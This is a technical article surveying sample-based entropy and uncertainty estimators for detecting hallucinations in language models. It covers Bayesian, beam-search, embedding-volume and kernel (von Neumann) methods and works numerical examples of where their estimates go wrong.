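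The rule can waste samples because it requires a precise entropy estimate even when every plausible value is on the same side of the threshold. Adaptive stopping can also add delay, because the detector must examine each answer before requesting the next, while a server can generate a fixed batch of ten answers in parallel.

### What the experiment found

Ciosek and colleagues tested Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Mistral Small (24 billion) on the datasets TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions (questions people typed into a search engine) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). They generated 100 answers per prompt at temperature 1 and drew smaller batches from these at random, with replacement. They tested on the 800 prompts not used for training.

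The detector had to predict errors in a separate low-temperature answer, as in Farquhar and colleagues' work. The table gives AUROC when every question receives the same number of samples. Its last two columns average the published results over all 12 combinations.

| Samples (N) | Counting, Llama 2 on TriviaQA | Bayesian, Llama 2 on TriviaQA | Counting, average | Bayesian, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
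| 1 | 0.500 | 0.688 | 0.500 | 0.703 |
| 2 | 0.670 | 0.737 | 0.677 | 0.749 |
| 5 | 0.734 | 0.763 | 0.765 | 0.781 |

The average advantage falls from 0.20 with one sample to 0.07 with two and 0.02 with five, as one would expect if the probabilities mainly make up for how few different scores counting can produce. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, the Bayesian estimator did about as well with five samples as the weighted form of semantic entropy did with ten (0.760 with averaging over tokens, 0.765 without).

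The published version of *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* reports that, overall, its method needs 53% of the samples that the approach of Farquhar and colleagues needs to reach the same AUROC. The study did not compare the scores with a reference entropy, so this saving applies to ranking questions, not to measuring entropy.

Methods that do not compute an entropy sometimes did better with few samples. One such method, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its answer is correct. It reached 0.731 for Mistral on Natural Questions, while the Bayesian estimator with two samples reached 0.705. The adaptive Bayesian method needed an average of at least three samples to outperform such methods with Mistral, but it outperformed them at every average sample size with the two Llama models.

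### Steering the model towards other meanings

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, keep the Dirichlet belief, the probability limits and the stopping rule, but replace the prior learned from training prompts with one made for each question. They sample one answer and measure how much removing each token changes the sentence's meaning. They then compute a weighted perplexity, the inverse of the typical token probability, with the important tokens counting most. If every important token had a probability of 0.5, the weighted perplexity would be 2.

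That number becomes the mean of a Poisson distribution over K, and Bayes' rule updates the distribution as answers arrive. The update as printed averages over a distribution that already includes those answers, so it counts them twice. The prior needs no training prompts, but it assumes that uncertainty about tokens reflects the number of meanings. Synonyms can make a token uncertain when only one meaning is possible, and a confident mistake gives a perplexity near 1.

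The method also generates new answers by replacing an important token in an existing answer with one of the three most likely alternatives and letting the model continue from there. If the first answer was that the painter came from Lyon, the software might force "Grenoble" at the same point. This finds new meanings faster than random sampling, which often produces the same answers again.

The forced answer does not come from the model's own distribution, so counting it in full would exaggerate its probability. Sun and colleagues weight the answer by the probability the model gave the forced token. If "Grenoble" had a probability of 0.05, the answer counts as one twentieth of a sample. The weights are correct only under particular assumptions about how the software chooses the token. The method also cannot force a token outside the top three.

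After weighting, the software rescales the parameters of the Dirichlet belief so that their total grows by one for each answer, however small its weight. One ordinary answer and one forced answer with a weight of 0.05 therefore give the same total as two ordinary answers. The variance may then fall, and sampling may stop, sooner than the evidence justifies.

Sun and colleagues tested three models on four question sets, setting the variance limit so that the new method's average number of samples matched the fixed number given to the other methods. Ordinary semantic entropy had a mean AUROC across the 12 combinations of 0.70 with two samples and 0.80 with five. The new method reached 0.80 with an average of two samples and 0.86 with an average of five. They report saving about 50% of samples at small sample sizes.

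They also removed parts of the method one at a time, using Llama 3.1 on TriviaQA:

| Version | AUROC, average of 2 samples | AUROC, average of 5 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.855 | 0.913 |
| Random sampling in place of forced tokens | 0.823 | 0.892 |
| K set to one more than the meanings seen | 0.812 | 0.878 |
| Same number of samples for every question | 0.798 | 0.885 |
| Same number of samples, no Bayesian estimate | 0.759 | 0.866 |

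With an average of two samples, adaptive stopping contributed more than the forced tokens (0.057 against 0.032). Many questions in CoQA needed only one or two samples, while most questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, used close to the average budget of five.

The study's method of labelling errors probably raised all these figures. GPT-4.1 checked three answers to each question, and the study counted the question as a hallucination if any of them contradicted the truth. For the 90/10 question, if the common meaning is right and the rare one wrong, at least one of three answers is wrong 27% of the time. So disagreement between answers helps determine the label that a consistency-based detector has to predict. Some test sets were also very unbalanced. Llama 2 hallucinated on 98.5% of SimpleQA questions, so the AUROC there depends on the few questions it got right.

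### The probability of answers that did not appear

A simpler approach is to add up the model's probabilities for the distinct answers in the batch and subtract the total from 1. The remainder is the combined probability of all the answers that did not appear. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025) tested this remainder by itself as an uncertainty score in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*.

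In their example, the question is where St Peter's Basilica and the Sistine Chapel are. The model starts its answer with "vatican" with probability 0.8, then either stops with probability 0.6 or adds "city" with probability 0.4. The answer "vatican" therefore has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and "vatican city" has 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which leaves 0.20 for all other answers. If the software ignored the probability of stopping, it would give "vatican" a probability of 0.8, which already includes the 0.32 for "vatican city", so the two answers would add up to 1.12.

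The remainder resembles the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, but it does not depend on counts. After one sample, Good–Turing always gives 1, because the only meaning seen has appeared exactly once. The remainder is 0.05 if the answer's probability was 0.95, and 0.90 if it was 0.10.

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues compared the scores on 500 TriviaQA questions with one model, Falcon 40B, asking once for brief answers and once for full sentences. The remainder predicted errors about as well as an entropy that ignores meaning, even with one sample. A version that averaged the probabilities over tokens did worst, and it got much worse as the number of samples grew. Averaged values can add up to far more than 1, so subtracting them from 1 no longer gives a meaningful remainder.

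The remainder is the total probability of unseen wordings, some of which may repeat a meaning already in the batch. It is therefore at least as large as the missing mass, the probability of unseen meanings, and can be much larger for long answers. For example, a ten-token sentence whose tokens each have probability 0.8 has a probability of about 0.11. If it is the only wording sampled, the remainder is about 0.89, even if every other likely wording means the same thing.

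The opposite error occurs when the model divides its probability between answers that have both appeared. If Lyon and Grenoble each have probability 0.5, the true entropy is 0.69 nats, but the remainder is 0 once both have appeared. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose combining the remainder with an entropy estimate, which is close to what the Bayesian estimator does with its lower limits.

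### Replacing random samples with the most likely answers

Random sampling produces more duplicates when answers are short. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, found that 30% to 50% of the outputs in batches of ten were duplicates when answers had two to four tokens, compared with about 17% for answers of eight tokens or more. Duplicates are useful to a method that relies on counts because they show which answers are common, but they add much less when the detector already has the probability of each answer.

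Fadeeva and colleagues therefore use beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most likely ones at each step. It returns N different answers, and they weight each by its probability divided by the total probability of all N. Their main score, *dissimilarity*, is the weighted average of how much the other answers differ in meaning from the answer the user receives.

Beam search involves no random draws, so two runs on an unchanged model give the same score and the same flag. However, the score is biased because it ignores answers outside the beam. If m is the total probability of the answers in the beam, and δ is the difference in average dissimilarity between answers inside and outside it, the error of the beam score is (1 − m)δ. The typical error of N random samples is σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the dissimilarity of a single sample. Beam search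 is more accurate when (1 − m)δ is smaller than σ/√N.

Since nobody can measure δ directly, Fadeeva and colleagues offer a condition that should guarantee this for any distribution: m > 1 − 1/(2√N), which is m > 0.842 for ten answers. They report that 22.7% of 2,000 TriviaQA questions meet it with Gemma 3 4B. But the proof uses the largest possible value of σ, which can make random sampling look less accurate than it is, so the guarantee does not hold.

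Suppose the beam contains ten wordings of "Lyon" with a total probability of 0.87, and the other 13% consists of many less likely wordings of "Dijon". If the user receives "Lyon", the true dissimilarity is 0.13. Beam search estimates 0, an error of 0.13, while ten random samples have a typical error of 0.11. Beam search does guarantee a smaller error when the beam's total probability m exceeds N/(N + 1), which is 0.909 for N = 10 answers, but fewer questions can meet this condition. The example also shows the method's main weakness, that its differently worded answers may all have the same meaning.

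Beam search usually helped in practice. Fadeeva and colleagues tested six models on six question sets, using a ranking score that is 0 for random order and 1 for perfect order. With ten answers, switching from random samples to beam search raised the average score for dissimilarity with every model, by 0.001 to 0.046. On TriviaQA, beam search came close to its best result with only three to five answers, while random sampling improved more slowly and stayed behind. Beam search is useless with one answer, because the dissimilarity method then compares the model's most likely answer with itself.

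The study also applied beam search to semantic entropy, and the average score for Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.40 to 0.47. Part of this gain may come from a change of formula. The beam version uses Shannon entropy, but the random-sampling version, as printed, averages −ln p equally over the clusters. For clusters of 6, 3 and 1 samples, that average is 1.34, while the Shannon entropy is 0.90.

The benefit disappeared for answers of about seven tokens or more. Long answers have so many possible wordings that ten of them cover little of the total probability, and random samples rarely repeat. A mixed strategy takes a few answers from beam search, draws the rest at random from the remaining answers, and divides the leftover probability equally among the random ones. For Gemma 3 4B, a mixture with four beam answers did slightly better than pure beam search on TriviaQA (0.784 against 0.771) but worse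 on CoQA (0.516 against 0.561). No mixture was best in every case, so a user would have to tune the proportions for each model and type of question.

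## Entropy estimated from embeddings and the effect of dimension

Two-way entailment gives a yes-or-no verdict on each pair of answers. If a painter was born in Lyon, Grenoble counts as no closer to the truth than Tokyo. Answers in the same cluster count as identical, however they are worded. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) object in *Semantic Volume* that semantic entropy ignores these differences in wording. Their detector, like several others, uses an embedding model instead of clustering. The model turns each answer into a vector of d numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together, and the detector measures how widely the vectors spread.

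This approach is quick and needs only the text of the answers. Li and colleagues embedded the answers to 5,000 questions in about three minutes on one graphics processor. The difficulty is statistical, because each batch has only 20 vectors, each with 1,536 numbers.

The usual measure of uncertainty for continuous quantities is differential entropy, −∫ f ln f, where f is the probability density (probability per unit volume). If a number is equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval of length L, its differential entropy is ln L nats, which is 0 when L = 1 and −0.69 when L = ½.

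### Answers that repeat word for word

As the interval shrinks to a point, ln L falls to minus infinity. Similarly, when a model always replies "Lyon", the embedding vectors are identical and occupy no volume, so their differential entropy is minus infinity.

Strictly speaking, the differential entropy of embedded answers is minus infinity for every question, even when the model's answers vary. A language model builds its answers from a finite list of tokens, so each answer it can give has a positive probability. If it replies "Lyon" half the time, half of the probability sits on a single point, where the density is infinite. A model that always answers "Lyon" therefore gets the same value as one that alternates between "Lyon" and "Grenoble".

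A smooth density can be a useful approximation if the answers are long and seldom repeat. It is a poor one for short answers, which often repeat, as Fadeeva and colleagues found. If one wording has a probability of 0.5, it appears at least twice in 99% of ten-answer batches. Li and colleagues describe exact repeats as rare in their data, but in one of their examples, a question about which country the Ebro is in, five sampled answers are all "Spain".

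### What the number means when answers do not repeat

Suppose the wordings of each meaning form a small cloud of vectors, and the clouds do not overlap. Then

differential entropy = semantic entropy + average differential entropy within the clouds.

The second term can be much larger in magnitude than the first. In the painter example, with answers split 6, 3 and 1, semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. If each cloud is a 10-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05 in every direction, the second term is −15.8 and the total is −14.9. If the model phrases its answers more uniformly, so that the standard deviation is 0.025, the total falls to −21.8. A model that always answers Lyon, but with the more varied phrasing, would score −15.8, well above the model that splits its answers among three cities with the more uniform phrasing.

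The formula also has no term for the distance between the clouds, so once they are separate, moving the Grenoble cloud further from the Lyon cloud leaves the differential entropy unchanged. If a detector gave up clustering in order to measure how different the meanings are, an exact differential entropy would not provide that measure.

Differential entropy also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every vector by 2 adds d ln 2 to the entropy, or 13.9 nats at d = 20, even though the answers haven't changed. A threshold chosen with one embedding model is therefore meaningless for another.

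### Estimating density from the nearest neighbour

The best-known estimator that assumes no particular shape for the density is due to Kozachenko and Leonenko, who published it in 1987. It works from the distance between each vector and its nearest neighbour:

1. For each vector i, find the distance rᵢ to the closest other vector in the batch.
2. Draw a ball of radius rᵢ around the vector. Its volume is c rᵢᵈ, where c is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions.
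3. Treat the density as constant inside the ball. A small ball means a high density, and a large one a low density.
4. Average the logarithms of the volumes, and add a correction for having used only one neighbour.

The result is

estimate = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)) + ln c + (d/N) Σ ln rᵢ.

For four points on a line at 0.10, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90, the nearest-neighbour distances are 0.05, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.30, and c, the length of an interval of radius 1, is 2. The estimate is 1.83 + 0.69 − 2.10 = 0.43 nats. If the second point moves from 0.15 to 0.101, the estimate drops to −1.53. If it moves to exactly 0.10, two of the distances are zero and the estimate is minus infinity.

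A single repeated answer breaks the estimator. If it uses the third-nearest neighbour instead of the nearest, it fails only when at least four answers coincide. *Analysis of k-Nearest Neighbor Distances with Application to Entropy Estimation* (Singh and Póczos, 2016) assumes that no points repeat, because its proofs require the logarithm of the distance to be finite.

### How the error depends on dimension

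*Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (Gao, Oh and Viswanath, 2016) proves bounds on the estimator's error for densities confined to a bounded region. Apart from logarithmic factors, the variance is at most of order 1/N and the bias at most of order N^(−1/d). The variance shrinks with N as it does for a plug-in estimate of semantic entropy, but the bias also depends on dimension because the ball has to reach the nearest vector. Halving a ball's radius divides its volume by 2ᵈ, so halving the distance to the nearest vector takes about 2ᵈ times as many vectors.

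At that rate, halving the bias takes about a thousand times as many samples at d = 10 and a million times as many at d = 20. For the full 1,536 dimensions, the factor has 463 digits. Because the variance falls at the same rate in any dimension, estimates from repeated batches could be close to each other but far from the true entropy.

These figures come from an upper bound, and the actual bias may fall much faster. The slow rate comes from the edges of the region. Near an edge, part of the ball lies where no vectors can fall, so the nearest neighbour is further away than it would be at the same density in the interior. Gao and colleagues give a rate of N^(−2/d) for the interior.

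Singh and Póczos obtained a bound on the bias of order N^(−β/D). Here β measures the smoothness of the density, with useful values up to 2, and D is the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the vectors vary. A curve drawn in a room has an intrinsic dimension of 1, though each of its points has three coordinates. If the answers to a question varied smoothly in only four directions, with β = 2, halving the bound would take four times as many samples, regardless of how many coordinates the embeddings had.

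Bell-shaped densities have no edge, but some vectors in their thin tails can be very far from any neighbour. Zhao and Lai (2018), in *Analysis of KNN Information Estimators for Smooth Distributions*, showed that the original estimator can fail to converge for some smooth densities. They capped the distances and obtained a bias of order N^(−2/(d+2)), again up to a logarithmic factor. They also proved that no estimator can do much better over the whole class of densities they considered.

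| Samples needed to halve the bias bound | d = 4 | d = 10 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded region with edges | 16 times | 1,024 times | 1,048,576 times |
| Smooth density, no edge effects (β = 2) | 4 times | 32 times | 1,024 times |
| Smooth density with tails, capped distances | 8 times | 64 times | 2,048 times |

None of these rates gives an error in nats for a particular batch, because the constants depend on the density. Gao and colleagues illustrate how much the constants can matter with a uniform distribution over a rectangle of length L and width 1/L. The rectangle's area is always 1, so the differential entropy is always 0. But for any N, increasing L moves the points farther apart and can make the estimate arbitrarily large. This happens because the estimator uses round balls even when the data are thin in one direction. The embeddings of sampled answers could easily have this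 shape, for instance if the answers differ in little but the city they name.

### Errors at small sample sizes

For a standard Gaussian, we can calculate the average error directly. With two vectors, the nearest-neighbour estimate is almost exactly right on average at d = 1, but 2.2 nats too high at d = 10 and 5.3 nats too high at d = 20. With ten vectors, a numerical approximation gives average errors of about 0.7 nats at d = 10 and 2.7 nats at d = 20. Five times as many samples therefore roughly halve the error at d = 20, a much larger reduction than the bounds guarantee.

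The error is also the same for large and small round Gaussians, so a detector could still rank them correctly. Ranking becomes less accurate when the embeddings for different questions form distributions with different shapes.

*Estimation of Shannon differential entropy* (Madukaife and Ho, 2024) compares 27 estimators on 10,000 simulated batches per setting, with 10, 50 or 100 samples per batch and up to five dimensions. Nearest-neighbour estimators were generally less accurate than the alternatives. The most accurate methods in one dimension use the gaps between sorted values, so they do not extend to vectors, which have no natural order.

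Ten samples are few for estimating entropy, even in one dimension. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, Vasicek's standard gap-based method had a typical error of 0.45 to 0.57 nats with ten samples, depending on its setting, and about 0.10 nats with a hundred. The best of 16 gap-based methods had an error of 0.14 nats with ten samples.

In *A non-parametric k-nearest neighbour entropy estimator*, Lombardi and Pant (2015) tested entropy estimators in up to 80 dimensions with 10,000 samples. Even with that many samples, the error of the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator grew to 35% of the true entropy for one family of distributions and about 150% for another. Their own version, which fits a small Gaussian around each point, kept the error below 5% and 20% respectively. But each fit used 200 neighbours, ten times as many vectors as a hallucination detector usually has in total.

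### The Gaussian shortcut

A detector can avoid nearest neighbours by assuming that the whole batch comes from one Gaussian. The differential entropy then depends only on the covariance matrix Σ, a d × d table that records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together:

differential entropy = ½ ln det Σ + (d/2) ln(2πe).

The determinant det Σ is the product of the eigenvalues of Σ, which are the variances along the cloud's main axes, so log det Σ is the sum of the logarithms of those variances.

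A Gaussian has the largest differential entropy of any distribution with the same covariance, so the formula overestimates the entropy of any other distribution. Suppose vectors on a line form two equally likely clusters, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, whose centres are 1 apart. The true differential entropy is −0.88 nats, but the formula gives 0.73. If the centres are 0.5 apart, the true value is still −0.88, but the formula gives 0.05. The formula's estimate does rise with the distance between meanings, as its users want, but only because it treats the two clusters as one wide Gaussian.

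The covariance matrix also has to come from the batch. If the vectors really are Gaussian, standard results give the exact bias and scatter of the estimated entropy, whatever the true covariance. For d = 10 they are:

| Samples (N) | Bias (nats) | Standard deviation (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −∞ | – |
| 11 | −5.65 | 1.59 |
| 20 | −1.82 | 0.62 |
| 100 | −0.29 | 0.23 |

When N and d are fixed, the bias is the same for every question, so it does not change the ranking. In ten dimensions, a scatter of 0.62 nats is equivalent to changing the cloud's width by about 6%. Twenty samples are therefore enough to rank ten-dimensional Gaussian clouds by size, though the entropy estimates are nearly 2 nats too low.

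### Fewer answers than dimensions

The bias is infinite at N = 10 because N answers can vary in at most N − 1 directions, however many numbers each vector contains. To compute a covariance, the software first subtracts the average vector from each vector. The N centred vectors then add up to zero, so the last is always minus the sum of the others and adds no new direction. Three answers, for example, vary within a plane at most.

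If N is no larger than d, the cloud of embeddings has no width in at least d − N + 1 directions. With ten answers in 1,536 dimensions, there are at least 1,527 such directions. The covariance matrix has a zero eigenvalue for each one, so its determinant is zero and the logarithm of the determinant is minus infinity.

The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a small constant ε to every eigenvalue. Each empty direction then contributes ln ε to the log-determinant. The 1,527 empty directions contribute −10,548 in total when ε = 0.001 and −21,096 when ε = 0.000001. These totals reflect the choice of ε and contain no information about the answers.

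Repeated answers can affect how questions are ranked because they change the number of empty directions, so ε no longer adds the same constant to every score. If the painter's ten answers consist of only three different texts, the vectors span two directions instead of nine. Seven more eigenvalues become zero, and ε replaces them as well. The smaller ε is, the more the score depends on how many different texts the batch contains, and the less on how far apart they are.

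Detectors can reduce the number of empty directions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few directions in which the vectors vary most, but this adds no information. When fitted to a single batch of N answers, PCA finds at most N − 1 directions, and the variances along them are still estimates from those N answers.

### EigenScore and Semantic Volume

*INSIDE* introduced EigenScore, an early detector of this kind, in 2024. EigenScore takes its vectors from a middle layer of the language model that wrote the answers, so it needs access to the model's internals. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each vector has about 4,096 dimensions, and the standard setting uses ten answers without reducing the dimension. The software computes an N × N matrix of covariances between the N answers, which leaves out most of the empty directions. It then adds 0.001 to each eigenvalue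 and averages the logarithms. Any direction lost to a repeated answer still enters that average as ln 0.001, or −6.91. The score can rank batches by spread, but ten vectors are too few to estimate differential entropy in 4,096 dimensions.

Semantic Volume needs only the text. Li and colleagues draw 20 answers, scale each answer's 1,536-number embedding to length 1, and use PCA to reduce it to 20 numbers. They arrange the dot products between all pairs of vectors in a 20 × 20 matrix, add ε = 10⁻¹⁰ to the diagonal, and take the log-determinant. Without ε, the determinant would be the squared volume of the box-like shape whose edges are the vectors. For two vectors, this shape is a parallelogram, whose area shrinks to zero as the vectors approach the same direction.

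The method can also look for ambiguous questions by comparing 20 expanded paraphrases of a question instead of 20 answers. For this task, PCA reduces each embedding to ten dimensions. With 20 vectors in ten dimensions, at least ten eigenvalues are zero, so ε contributes −230 to every score.

A determinant multiplies all the eigenvalues together, so ε matters most where they are smallest. This undercuts Li and colleagues' argument that ε is too small to affect the measurement because it is negligible beside the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Leaving PCA aside, if all 20 answers are "Ireland", one eigenvalue is 20, the rest are zero, and the score is −434.5. If one answer becomes "Republic of Ireland", with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the others (1 means the same direction), the score rises to −413.2. If that answer's similarity were only 0.5, the score would be −411.8. The new wording adds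 about 21 points, and a real change of meaning adds only 1.4 more. Without the entailment checker, the method again counts paraphrases as disagreement.

According to a theorem in the same paper, if the vectors are Gaussian, the score equals their differential entropy plus a constant. The proof assumes that all the vectors have about the same length before scaling, and it takes the square of that length to be the total variance, which is true only if the vectors are centred on zero. In that case, halving the length of every vector would lower the differential entropy by 13.9 nats at d = 20, but the scaled vectors, and so the score, would not change. The "constant" in the proof includes the total variance, which differs between questions. The proof also relies on the estimated covariance approaching the true one as N grows, but the experiments use 20 answers in 20 dimensions.

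Li and colleagues checked the Gaussian assumption by comparing the vectors' distances from their mean with those a Gaussian would produce. The fit passed their threshold of R² = 0.8 for 71.4% of the batches of answers and 90.5% of the batches of paraphrases. They present the theorem as a way to interpret the score, which is safer than treating the score as a measured entropy.

Entropy estimated from embeddings did well as a ranking score in the paper's tests. For answers by Llama 3.2 1B to TriviaQA questions, its AUROC was 0.797, compared with 0.739 for semantic entropy from the same number of samples. On SQuAD, with 15 samples, the AUROCs were 0.688 and 0.649. Reducing the dimension with PCA improved the F1 score over using all 1,536 dimensions, though the best number of dimensions depended on the task. More samples helped at first and then made little difference. With a larger embedding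 model, accuracy at identifying ambiguous questions was 56.8% from 5 paraphrases, 58.1% from 20 and 57.8% from 25, where guessing would give 50%.

### Geometric Volume

*Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures the region that the answers enclose. It also uses 20 answers and embeddings of 1,536 numbers, but reduces each embedding to 15 numbers with PCA. Archetypal analysis then finds 16 corner points near the outside of the cloud of answers, chosen so that a weighted average of the corners can approximate each answer. The score, Geometric Volume, is the logarithm of the volume between the corners, divided by the number of dimensions.

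A distribution confined to a region of volume V has a differential entropy of at most ln V, which the uniform distribution reaches. The entropy can be far below this limit, because one stray answer can enlarge the region a great deal without adding much uncertainty. For example, suppose 99% of the probability lies evenly in the first hundredth of an interval of length 1, and the remaining 1% is spread over the rest. The limit is 0, while the differential entropy is −4.5 nats.

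The upper limit also applies only if the region contains every answer the model could give, and a region built from a batch does not. Two numbers drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 are always less than 1 apart, so the logarithm of the gap is below the true entropy of 0. The shortfall grows quickly with dimension. In a 15-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a shape with 16 corners can fill at most one ten-millionth of the volume. If the vectors were uniform over the cube, their entropy would be 0, but the supposed upper limit from 16 of them would be −16.1 or lower. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that the limit holds only to the extent that the estimated region matches the true one.

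These tiny volumes make the added constant important again. Phillips and colleagues suggest adding a value such as 10⁻¹² to the volume before taking its logarithm. With vectors of length 1, a 15-dimensional shape with 16 corners has a volume of at most 5 × 10⁻¹², and only 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ if the corners are all 1 apart. With that constant, every score from complete agreement to the widest possible disagreement would lie between −1.84 and −1.72. Adding the same constant to each volume keeps the questions in the same order, so the AUROC does not change, but the score has little to do with the size of the entropy.

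Phillips and colleagues describe Geometric Volume as tighter than Semantic Volume because a box built on the same edges has 15! times the volume of their shape. That factor adds 27.9 to the logarithm for every question, so it cannot affect a ranking. Semantic Volume also measures its edges from the origin, while Geometric Volume measures them from one of the shape's corners, so shifting all the embeddings by the same amount changes only Semantic Volume.

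Varying one setting at a time on TriviaQA gave these results:

| Setting | Values tried | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per question | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0.705, 0.731, 0.744, 0.752 |
| Dimensions kept by PCA | 2, 5, 10, 15 | 0.692, 0.746, 0.752, 0.753 |
| Corner points | 4, 8, 12, 16 | 0.753 in every case |

Five dimensions do almost as well as fifteen, which suggests that most of the useful variation lies in a few directions. With four corner points, the score is the volume of a three-dimensional shape, and it ranks questions exactly as well as a score that uses fifteen dimensions. A ranking that needs so little of the distribution is evidence that the score measures spread well, but not that it estimates entropy accurately. The gain from extra samples is harder to interpret. PCA can keep at most four dimensions from five answers, so larger batches may have done better partly because they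 could use more dimensions.

Whether Geometric Volume or Semantic Volume outperformed semantic entropy depended on the model and the questions. Four models were each tested on four sets of questions with known answers, and Geometric Volume had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 10 of the 16 pairings. Semantic Volume, which had been clearly ahead in the tests by Li and colleagues, beat semantic entropy in only 2. On medical questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.720 for semantic entropy, 0.672 for Geometric Volume and 0.562 for Semantic Volume, all from 20 samples.

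## Entropy estimated from a similarity matrix

A single repeated answer can dominate a log-determinant score because it makes one eigenvalue zero. The von Neumann entropy instead treats the eigenvalues as probabilities, so a zero eigenvalue adds nothing to it. A detector that uses this entropy can therefore score a batch with repeated answers without adding an arbitrary constant.

The calculation has three steps:

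1. Compare every answer with every other answer and with itself, using a similarity that equals 1 for identical answers. The results form an N × N matrix.
2. Divide every entry by N. The diagonal then adds up to 1, and so do the eigenvalues.
3. Compute −Σ λ ln λ over the eigenvalues λ.

For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. A similarity of 0.9 gives eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05 and an entropy of 0.20 nats. A similarity of 0.5 gives eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and an entropy of 0.56 nats. The entropy is 0 for identical answers and ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for unrelated ones.

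The similarity matrix can't have negative eigenvalues, because the entropy formula takes their logarithms. One eigenvalue is negative if, for example, answer B has a similarity of 0.9 to both A and C, but A and C have a similarity of 0. Kernels are similarity functions whose matrices never have negative eigenvalues. Two common ones are cosine similarity and the Gaussian kernel, exp(−r²/(2σ²)), where r is the distance between two embeddings and σ is the kernel's width.

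### Clusters as a special case

Suppose the similarity is 1 within a meaning cluster and 0 between clusters. If we list the answers cluster by cluster, the matrix consists of square blocks of ones, with zeros elsewhere. A block of m ones on each side has one non-zero eigenvalue, m, which becomes m/N when we divide the matrix by N. The non-zero eigenvalues are therefore the cluster frequencies, and the von Neumann entropy equals the plug-in estimate. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any clustering. The painter's ten answers, in clusters of 6, 3 and 1, give non-zero eigenvalues of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.90 nats, as before.

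Intermediate similarities can lower or raise the score. If the three cities have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, the painter's score falls from 0.90 to 0.71, because the detector now treats Lyon and Grenoble as partly the same answer. Differential entropy does not account for this partial overlap in meaning once the clouds of embeddings are separate. But similarities below 1 within a cluster raise the score. Ten wordings of "Lyon" with a similarity of 0.9 between each pair score 0.50 nats, although they all mean the same thing.

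### The ceiling and the growth with N

The similarity matrix for N answers has N eigenvalues. The entropy is largest when they all equal 1/N, so the score cannot exceed ln N. If the matrix holds cosine similarities between vectors of d numbers, the score also cannot exceed ln d, because at most d of the eigenvalues are non-zero.

The average score also rises with N. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) proved this for the Vendi score, a measure of how varied a set of images or texts is. The Vendi score is e raised to the von Neumann entropy, and people read it as an effective number of distinct items. The proof applies the leave-one-out argument from section 2 to matrices instead of cluster frequencies, and the average again stays below the value for infinitely many samples. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training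 Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) extended these results to a conditional entropy, which measures how much outputs vary beyond the variation in their prompts.

Because the entropy estimate grows with N, entropies from batches of different sizes are not directly comparable. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) samples several answers to each of several rewordings of a question. The method computes the von Neumann entropy of all the answers together, subtracts the average entropy within each rewording, and treats the remainder as ambiguity in the question. Suppose there are five rewordings with four answers each, the rewording makes no difference, and every answer has one of five equally likely meanings. With similarities of 0 or 1, the pooled entropy averages 1.50 nats and the entropy within a rewording averages 1.00, so the method would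 report 0.50 nats of ambiguity where there is none. Dividing each entropy by the logarithm of its own sample count would make the remainder negative instead of correcting it.

### How large the shortfall is

Farnia and colleagues tested a case where the true entropy is known. They placed up to 16,384 tight, equally likely clusters at the corners of a cube in up to 14 dimensions and used a kernel too narrow to link them. Each cluster then acts as a separate outcome, so the error is the same as for a plug-in estimate. With 20,000 samples, the average entropy estimate is about 0.03 nats too low for 1,024 clusters and about 0.47 nats too low for 16,384, which is equivalent to an effective number of about 10,200 clusters instead of 16,384.

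On real data nobody knows the true value, and the computation needed for the eigenvalues grows as N³, which limits exact scores to about 20,000 samples. With a Gaussian kernel, Farnia and colleagues found that scores for three image collections were still rising substantially at that limit. Ospanov and Farnia found the same for images, video and GPT-4 paragraphs about 100 countries in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024). With cosine similarity on 768-dimensional image embeddings, however, the score had almost settled by 5,000 samples.

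A collection of photographs or paragraphs on many subjects varies in far more ways than the answers to one question, so these numbers are not targets for a hallucination detector.

Wu and Farnia compared the training text of the OLMo language model with text sampled from the model, using 20,000 pairs of a short prefix and its continuation. The effective number of continuations was 339 in the training text and 297 in the sampled text, a difference of 0.13 nats. Both figures come from the same number of samples, so the difference reflects how varied the model's text is rather than the estimator's error.

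### Corrections that change the target

Most of the corrections in these studies act on the generator. Farnia and colleagues reward diversity during training, steer the model towards it during sampling, or give unequal weights to existing samples. In one test on faces, reweighting raised the effective number from 210 to 248. In a hallucination detector, reweighting would distort the evidence. If a model answered "Lyon" nine times and "Dijon" once, weighting the answers towards an even split would make the model look more uncertain than it is.

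Ospanov and Farnia changed the score instead. Their truncated version keeps only the t largest eigenvalues and divides the remaining probability equally among them. They also studied an order-2 entropy, −ln Σλ², where Σλ² is the average squared similarity over all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself.

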